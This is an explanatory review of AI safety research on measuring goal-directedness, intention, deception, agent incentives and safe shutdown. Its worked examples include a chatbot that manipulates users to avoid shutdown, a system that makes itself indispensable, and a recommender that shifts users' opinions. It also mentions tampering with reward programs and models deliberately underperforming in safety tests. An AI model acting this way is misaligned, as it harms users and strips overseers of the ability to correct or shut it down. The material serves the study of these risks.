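An observer often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing exactly what it is. For instance, a content recommender may be trying to shift users' opinions, but in an unknown direction. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by taking the highest score across a class of utilities, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three utilities to consider: getting the cheese is better, not getting it is better, or the mouse is indifferent.

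For systems that make many decisions in a row, the algorithm adjusts β repeatedly, raising it if the system earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it otherwise. When the utility function is known, this leads to the right answer. When it is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search may not find the best utility function, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the score.

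The researchers tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid of squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind pushes it up an extra square with probability 0.3. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of an optimal policy each time.

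| Number of goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The authors explain that reaching a goal is weaker evidence of trying when the goal is easy to reach. The score for the true reward does fall at first, but it rises again at four squares. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search reached only 34.3, although it could have scored 37.8 by settling on the true reward.

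In the other experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time. With 10% random actions it scored 2.4 for the true reward, with 50% it scored 0.20, and with 90% it scored 0.008. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is large for a policy that is still right most of the time. A likely reason is that MEG's model of an imperfect agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent was as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on what kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

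MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. Computing the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation for large problems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. The choice of target variables matters even more. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

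### Intention and deception

MEG also doesn't identify which effects of an action were the reason for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention to address this. Under its definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good as the chosen one, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. This definition adds the outcome to an alternative action, whereas Carey's subtractive intent removes it from the chosen action.

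In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the money is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 2, so the fire is worth 8 and doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob were guaranteed the money, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, less than the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

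Sometimes no single outcome is reason enough to act. Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, but she wouldn't donate for any one of these alone. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good as the chosen action. For Alice, that set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

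The definition also applies separately to each set of circumstances. Suppose a recommender gets utility when a user keeps watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on. The recommender can't cause the user to fall asleep, so it doesn't intend the watching that results. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner can give the opposite answer, because it is based on the best possible outcome, whether or not the agent can influence that outcome.

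Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. The concepts still differ, because intention covers only outcomes that give the agent a reason to act.

They also offer a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The two versions agree if the agent behaves optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only when the change is a strict improvement.

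Their tests on real systems are now mainly of historical interest. In one, they reexamined agents trained on the video game CoinRun. An agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin right in front of it, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Other tests used GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user described a heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help.

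A third case exposed a weakness in the test. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the text until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintended. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. GPT-4's behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

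*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines deception in terms of intention, using a definition from earlier work by Ward, Everitt and others. One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

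Their example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, and attacks if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for pretending to be strong, so it pretends. If it were certain not to be attacked, it would retreat and get 3. The defender therefore pretends with the intention of preventing the attack, and it prevents the attack by giving the attacker a false belief, which makes this deception.

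### Do language models use what they can do?

Neither MEG nor the definition of intention separates lack of effort from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of earlier work, including the paper on MEG that Everitt had co-written. They define goal-directedness instead as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

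GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it uses all of its capabilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

It is difficult to estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its capabilities. The researchers chose tasks that divide into subtasks, tested each model on the subtasks separately, and used the results to simulate how well it should do on the whole task. All the tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks in a text-based environment.

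| Main task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that estimate its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
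| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build | All five |

In Plan and Execute, 20% of actions turn into random ones, and the environment inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia 20% of the time.

In Information Gathering, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A model may measure a block any number of times, and averaging four readings halves the typical error. The researchers first recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate one block's height. The simulation draws one of these errors for each block, adds it to the true height, and stacks the two blocks with the highest resulting estimates. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

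With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation shows that a certain model should average 17.3 cm, but it actually averages 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.78. (The last two heights are invented.)

In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models, all since superseded: three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and, given the margin of error, may have been using their full ability.

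The clearest sign of slack was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

A model's goal-directedness could differ from its performance, as the definition is meant to allow. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. The GPT-4 models built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers counted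 the models' measurements or checked how readily models rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

Prompts had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed well below the level predicted from its subtask results.

A rival explanation is that models do worse in long conversations. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the combined tasks, so conversation length wasn't the whole explanation. A harder problem is that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that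 they measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt.

*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, interprets the same results in the opposite way. It argues that the test has little room left to show whether later models are more goal-directed, because Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. The post also objects that the method works only where performance on a whole task can be predicted from performance on its parts. It says the method could still help detect models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, since an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign.

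### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has failed to pursue its goal or has misjudged its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by reading the agent's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the full text of grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and had it move to a goal square in each.

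The model made more wrong moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys mean progress.

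The team next trained small networks, known as probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the best probe identified the contents of about 70 to 76% of squares. Even in the largest grids, its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were off by less than two steps on average. The reconstructed map was imprecise but kept the information that mattered for the task.

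On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is suggestive, but a faulty reconstruction will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the single best reconstruction did. The reconstructions did better once the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

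The researchers used other probes to look for plans. A probe correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the reasoning, against 25% for guessing. With activity recorded after the reasoning, it was right 66.5% of the time, but plans five or more moves long had become harder to read. The researchers also altered the internal activity directly. This changed the model's choices only when they altered all the layers at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses the particular signals the probes read.

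Other recent work extends the idea. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, study whether an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal when it works unsupervised for a long time. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) treats goal-directedness as a continuum from simple physical systems to AI, and proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

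### The objection that no such measure is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticizes MEG.

They begin with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. By the same reasoning, a stone that can't move would count as goal-directed towards cheese.

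The published proposition about utilities a system can't affect covers both cases, so each scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that it may deal with the stone, but object that 0 is also the highest score available in these cases, which makes all behaviours "equally goal-directed". That is correct, but the score they share is zero, which would be a problem only for a measure that divides by the highest possible score. The 2025 measure does something similar, and Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it could help with these cases. By its formula, though, the stone's score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

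Their next example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the proposition applies here depends on how one models the situation. If the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy has the same expected utility, so the score is again 0 by the reasoning in the proposition's proof. If the utility also depends on the route, the mouse can affect it and may score above 0. They are right that the modeller's choice matters, although each choice gives a definite answer.

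The problem of granularity is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or be content to wait.

Experiments can separate some goals that fit the same behavior equally well. Suppose a mouse has only ever met cheddar and always goes to it. "Wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" both score 0.69. Now suppose brie replaces the cheddar on half the trials, and the mouse ignores the brie and moves at random. Over all the trials, "wants cheese" scores 0.13 and "wants cheddar" scores 0.35. But there is always another possibility that nobody has tested, such as a preference for one brand of cheddar. MacDermott and colleagues had already suggested that interventions might separate true goals from ones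 that happen to fit, and left this to future work.

The third objection concerns settings with more than one agent. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual formula for its probabilities no longer applies. Game theory has ways to break the loop, but they require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and strong assumptions about what the mice know. For example, if one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

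An analyst can still score one mouse by treating the other's settled behaviour as part of the environment. That may be good enough for prediction while the second mouse behaves the same way, but the score could change if that mouse adapts. The experiments on MEG involved only one agent, so this objection still applies to the settings that matter most in practice, where AI systems interact with people and each other.

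Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success, but they read a model's activity instead of its weights. They also recovered only the location of a goal that the prompt had already specified, which is a different problem from finding an unspecified goal.

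Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Several interpretations may fit equally well. They would prefer researchers to observe how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents. They are still open to using the measures as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where appropriate.

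The group's position is closer to this than the dispute suggests. The 2023 post says that agency is relative to the "frame" set by the variables in a model. MacDermott and colleagues write that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. Both statements and the proposition about utilities a system can't affect predate the critique.

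Another reply follows from the 2024 paper's starting point in Dennett, though the paper doesn't make it. If attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, a measure of that help doesn't have to be independent of modelling choices. Two analysts who agree on the variables, the candidate utilities and the environment should get the same score, and new behaviour can prove their predictions wrong. This defends MEG as a tool for prediction, but it doesn't show that a system has one true goal.

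The modelling choices matter most when someone compares systems or sets a limit. A mouse that makes one choice between two directions can score at most 0.69, but that score would be very low in CliffWorld, where an optimal agent scored 37.8. A regulator who wanted to cap goal-directedness would first have to specify the environment, the variables and the number of decisions, and a developer could dispute each choice.

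## Whether knowing an incentive exists is enough for safety

A designer who has found the agents in a system still has to decide what to do about their incentives. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano thought it was a good idea to apply the group's analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems, but he doubted that it could be a key part of a safety strategy. He warned that all his opinions in the session were half-baked.

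Christiano expected most useful systems to have some problematic control incentives, so a developer couldn't reject every system that had one. The developer would need to know how a particular system responds to its incentives, and once they knew that, they might not need the general framework. Christiano also thought the framework missed important cases such as actor-critic systems, in which one agent chooses actions to get favourable predictions from another.

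Carey replied that he basically agreed on the facts but was more hopeful about their implications. He accepted that nobody could remove control incentives on every variable. He had the more modest goal of proving, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive or that doing so is impossible under realistic assumptions. He conceded that the group had done little on safety in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into members' doctorates. Everitt replied that he was fairly confident the group's work on diagrams with several agents would deal with the case of the two agents.

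### The same incentive, a different choice

The content recommender example, which uses invented numbers, shows why the strength of an incentive matters. The moderate post scores 0.55, while the extreme post scores 0.50 plus whatever it gains from an 80% chance of shifting the user's opinion. Suppose a shifted opinion raises the user's chance of clicking on any post by either 0.2 or 0.01.

| Added by a shift in opinion | Score of extreme post | Score of moderate post | Post shown | Change in score if opinion were as the other post would leave it |
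|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | Extreme | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.55 | Moderate | +0.008 |

The diagram is the same in both rows, and so is the verdict. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by whether the last column differs from zero, and it does both times. Yet one recommender shifts opinions and the other leaves them alone. The switch comes when a shift adds 0.0625, a number that nobody could read off the arrows. (As in the earlier example, the weaker incentive would vanish if a shift affected only clicks on extreme posts.)

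Carey agreed with Christiano that safety work sometimes needs more specific quantities. The group had privately discussed directional ones, such as whether a particular decision causes a particular result. Such a quantity would distinguish a recommender that makes users more extreme from one that makes them more moderate.

Measuring an incentive's strength is harder than detecting its presence. To calculate the −0.16, an analyst has to know how often users would click on the extreme post if they held the opinions the moderate post would have left them with. Experiments alone can't provide this click rate, just as they can't provide the counterfactual clicks in Carey's redesign. In his 2024 thesis, Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram permits one. He suggests that a proof might resemble the one showing that variables that are not d-separated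 are almost always dependent.

### Removing a chosen incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a general method for the more modest goal. It applies the method to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are one example, because ranking them may be unethical. The market price of an asset is another, because influencing it on purpose may be illegal. The program that computes an agent's reward is a third, because an agent that tampered with it could also delete the penalty for tampering.

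The method trains an agent to ignore whatever it could gain by way of the delicate variable:

1. Choose a default behaviour, such as showing the moderate post.
2. Estimate how the delicate variable would develop under that default.
3. Score each possible action as if the delicate variable had developed that way, while everything else responds normally.
4. Train the agent on these scores.

With the numbers in the top row of the table, the recommender then chooses the moderate post, as it did under the earlier redesigns. If the estimate in step 2 depends on the action being considered, the incentive comes back.

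Designers can make that estimate in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy they trust. They can also use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. Current-RF optimisation uses the third method, since the agent judges the future by its present reward function.

In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path gains nothing from pushing, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate variable, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

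Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a recommender simulation that David Krueger and others built in 2020. In the simulation, neural networks choose among ten types of article for ten types of user and earn a reward for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become a little more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar's team treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

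They ran the simulation 100 times. All three kinds of estimate slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the simulated policy did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But the drift didn't stop, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users grow to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows the same topics more often.

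The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed correctly in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but there is no known general way to prove that one is stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals also assumed stability without acknowledging it.

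The designer also has to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly an ethical choice, and then draw the causal graph. They have to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is difficult when it is a belief. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments can't measure what the agent would have scored if the delicate variable had been left alone, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions to compute it.

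### Influence without an incentive

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) had already raised the problem of influence that survives the removal of an incentive. Their example is a mobile game that picks opponents for new players to sell them equipment. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and costs more. A new player who loses to an opponent with the flashy sword attributes the loss to the sword and buys one.

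The designers could remove the incentive to mislead players by scoring each match by what the player would buy if their original ranking of the items hadn't changed. This works if the match teaches the player only that swords are useful. But a match may change what players know about the game and how they rank the items at the same time. The score still counts purchases that result from what players learn, so a system that optimises the score can also change the rankings. Armstrong argued in the comments that such a system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the rankings on purpose.

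A member of the group agreed that an agent can still influence a variable even if it has no control incentive on it. The group had just changed its term to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect.

Another reader showed that the redesign can still do some good. Suppose a site offers five links in a row, and users follow each link to a post about cats with probability 0.5. They follow a first link about pandas with probability only 0.4, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they follow all the rest. Five cat links then yield 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda links yield 2. A recommender that plans as if opinions never change expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda links, so it shows cats. It gets about half as many clicks as it could, but it doesn't make users fonder of pandas. The same reader warned that if every available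 post changes opinions, no choice of objective will stop opinions from changing.

In the 2021 exchange, Carey said the group was beginning to study incentives of this sort and hadn't decided whether they were less dangerous. In his thesis, he defines them as impact incentives. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy, in at least one setting of the noise.

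Suppose the extreme post would get a click with probability 0.60 even from users whose opinions never changed. A recommender with the path-specific objective would then prefer it to the moderate post, which scores 0.55. The extreme post shifts opinions in 80% of cases, although the recommender's score doesn't depend on the shift. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, but it does have an impact incentive relative to a policy of showing the moderate post.

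A one-decision diagram permits an impact incentive on a variable exactly when directed paths lead from the decision to the variable and to a utility. The variable needn't lie on the path to the utility. This criterion is complete, like those for the other incentives, but much less useful for ruling out this incentive in a design, because once a decision can affect any utility, every variable downstream of the decision meets the criterion.

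A designer who worries about side effects can add a penalty for a variable moving away from its baseline. Carey notes that, oddly, this gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because it gains by holding the variable in place. Whether that incentive is welcome depends on the danger. It can help if the worry is that other people's posts will draw users into extremism, since the recommender then has a reason to suppress those posts. If the worry is that the recommender itself will manipulate users, a path-specific objective removes the motive and leaves them free to develop new interests.

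### Agents that respond to each other

Impact incentives also cover a version of Christiano's case of one agent optimising another's predictions. In this example, which Carey credits to Christiano, a Q-learner learns to predict the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest prediction. If the analyst takes the reward as the utility, the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, but that incentive disappears, as it did for the actor, if the utility is the predicted reward instead. Both diagrams permit an impact incentive, because the action still affects the state and the utility.

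This detects the influence but classifies it as a side effect, even though training may have tuned it closely to the program's goal. In reply to Christiano, Everitt proposed modeling the agents separately. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides the framework for doing so, called causal games.

A causal game assigns each decision and utility to an agent. In its mechanised version, each decision has a "rationality relation" that lists the policies the agent might choose, given all the other mechanisms. The list may have several entries because an agent can be indifferent between policies. If every agent plays a best response, the combinations of policies that satisfy all the relations are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing policy alone.

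A game can have several equilibria, so an analyst asks what holds in all of them or in at least one. In the earlier game, two agents each get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. Either matching pair is an equilibrium, so the first agent won't necessarily choose 1. Suppose the first agent is paid an extra 1.5 for choosing 1, and both agents know this before they settle their policies. Choosing 1 is then better for the first agent whatever the second does, and the second agent does best by matching it, so both choose 1 in every equilibrium. If the agents learned of the payment only after fixing their policies, their choices would not change.

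The single-agent criteria leave out this kind of adaptation. Hammond and colleagues also derive sound and complete graphical criteria for which mechanisms are relevant to an agent's choice of policy when all agents play best responses. But these criteria are not a complete test for incentives in games, and Carey's thesis still listed a full analysis as future work in June 2024.

Carey expects such an analysis to correct the single-agent results in two ways. A rival agent playing an equilibrium can't behave in just any way, so some incentives that the single-agent criteria permit may prove impossible. If the rival observes the agent's policy and responds to it, the policy can have effects through paths that the original diagram doesn't show, and incentives may arise that the criteria had ruled out. Missing an incentive is the more dangerous error for a designer who takes a diagram showing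 no harmful incentives as assurance that there are none.

### Three conditions for safe shutdown

In his reply to Christiano, Carey had singled out the shutdown button, among other variables. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) ask what would guarantee that an AI system does no harm, on average, to a person who can switch it off. Their answer involves how both the system and the person behave, not just incentives.

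The running example is a chatbot. Half of its users benefit from talking to it and get a utility of 1 if it keeps running, while the other half get −1. Everyone gets 0 if it shuts down. Left alone, users ask it to stop exactly when it is bad for them, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite.

| Chatbot's policy | Does it shut down for the right users? | Average utility for users |
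|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, and obeys | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulates, and obeys | No, it stops for those who benefit | −0.5 |
| Manipulates, and does the opposite of what users ask | Yes, because the two reversals cancel | 0.5 |

The middle row shows that obedience is not enough. Carey and Everitt require three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If someone requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, along with any other agents it has created.
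- **Vigilance.** The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be better off with the system shut down. They may also request it when they don't need to.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

Together these guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. The proof considers each thing the person might know when deciding whether to ask for shutdown. If they expect to do better with the system shut down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, they expect to do at least as well as under shutdown. On average, then, they do no worse than if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that their expected utility in that case is at least 0.

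Caution rules out the case where a system makes itself indispensable. Suppose a system's actions do its user 5 units of harm, but switching it off would now do 10. A vigilant user leaves it running, so the other two conditions hold and the user still suffers 5 units of harm.

The guarantee covers only average results, so a particular user may still come to harm. It also doesn't rule out manipulation unrelated to avoiding shutdown. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power, and those people would be right, by their own values, not to switch it off.

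The chatbot in the bottom row does as well as the honest one until its users change their minds. If they come to care only about whether it obeys them, it scores −1, while shutting down would have scored 0. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, under every change in people's values and behaviour that doesn't make them less vigilant, it leaves them at least as well off as shutdown would. This formalises "non-obstruction", an idea the researcher Alex Turner put forward in 2020. A system that merely works out for itself when to shut down, as this chatbot does, can fail the test.

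The paper also shows that removing an incentive may achieve little. Utility indifference, an older proposal, compensates a system for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction. But the system still has no reason to protect equipment that it would need only for shutting down, and it may create other agents that ignore the instruction.

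A later version, causal indifference, has the system plan for both the case where someone requests shutdown and the case where nobody does, while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. This path-specific objective gives the system a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid creating disobedient agents, but no reason to keep the person properly informed, so the method still has to assume that the person is vigilant.

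Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. If any policy meets the conditions, the algorithm returns one that does. But the definitions of vigilance and caution contain the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

In practice, they would have to approximate the conditions. The paper suggests using debates between AI advisers to keep people informed and penalties on irreversible effects to encourage caution. Even an obedient system needs a workable definition of shutdown. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and shutdown could be useless if the system has already handed its work to other agents.

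### From theorems to working systems

Carey drew on this work in his 2024 assessment of the whole approach. He wrote that the criteria and theorems can address only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is, while obedience, caution and vigilance depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. He advised researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop concepts first and then look for uses.

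He gives the example of getting an AI system to explain its decisions. Response incentives could identify the observations that would change an optimal decision, but they would not show how much each one mattered or whether the system could report its reasons.

Carey said the goal of applying the research to AI design had been partly met, and counted only a handful of practical experiments. These included the recommender simulation, which he called a toy model, and tests of intention in language models by Ward and colleagues. Other researchers had proposed using instrumental control incentives to measure manipulation, or using incentive concepts in safety audits.

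He thought the list was short partly because a designer has to know so much. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or a record of how users' preferences develop naturally. Most leading systems didn't use explicit causal models, and the user data could be expensive. A redesigned system might also perform worse than the one it replaced, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave the incentive in place.

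Some later work has used the diagrams for purposes other than ruling out an incentive before training. In causal influence prompting, for example, a language-model agent draws a CID of its own task, which could help it act more safely.

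## Where the causal model of a real system would come from

Every method described so far, from incentive analysis to path-specific objectives, starts from a causal model, and deployed systems don't come with one. Learning one from data is hard. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) calls learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors "practically intractable" when researchers can perform only a few interventions.

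Richens and Everitt (2024) acknowledge in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this difficulty has led some researchers to doubt whether causal methods for safe and ethical AI are practical. They respond by proving that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

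### Adapting to changed surroundings

The theorem applies to CIDs with one decision and one utility. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its parents. Unlike an SCM, it leaves out the equations and noise terms behind those probabilities. The agent may see only some of the variables. The observer knows the list of variables and the utility function, but not the arrows or the probabilities.

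A distribution shift is a change in the environment that alters these probabilities. Richens and Everitt consider shifts caused by local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as curing a disease in every patient or moving an object three squares to the left. They chose local interventions because an experimenter can apply them without knowing the graph. Making Y depend on X, by contrast, would create a loop if Y already caused X. They also allow mixtures, in which one local intervention happens with probability q and another otherwise.

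The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. The theorem assumes that this regret stays below some limit δ under every shift in the family. Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it had to detect the shift itself.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment was but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

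The best policy must also depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise an agent could adapt without knowing them. And the task must be "unmediated", meaning that the decision affects nothing in the environment that in turn affects the utility. Classifying an image usually meets this condition, but controlling a heater doesn't, because the heater changes the room's temperature.

In almost all environments, if regret is zero, the agent's policies determine every arrow and probability among the variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how spread out the results are but never their average. If regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.

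Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any of these shifts, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses a model this way. Its planner treats an unknown shift as an intervention on the model and updates its beliefs about the shift and the state of the world together.

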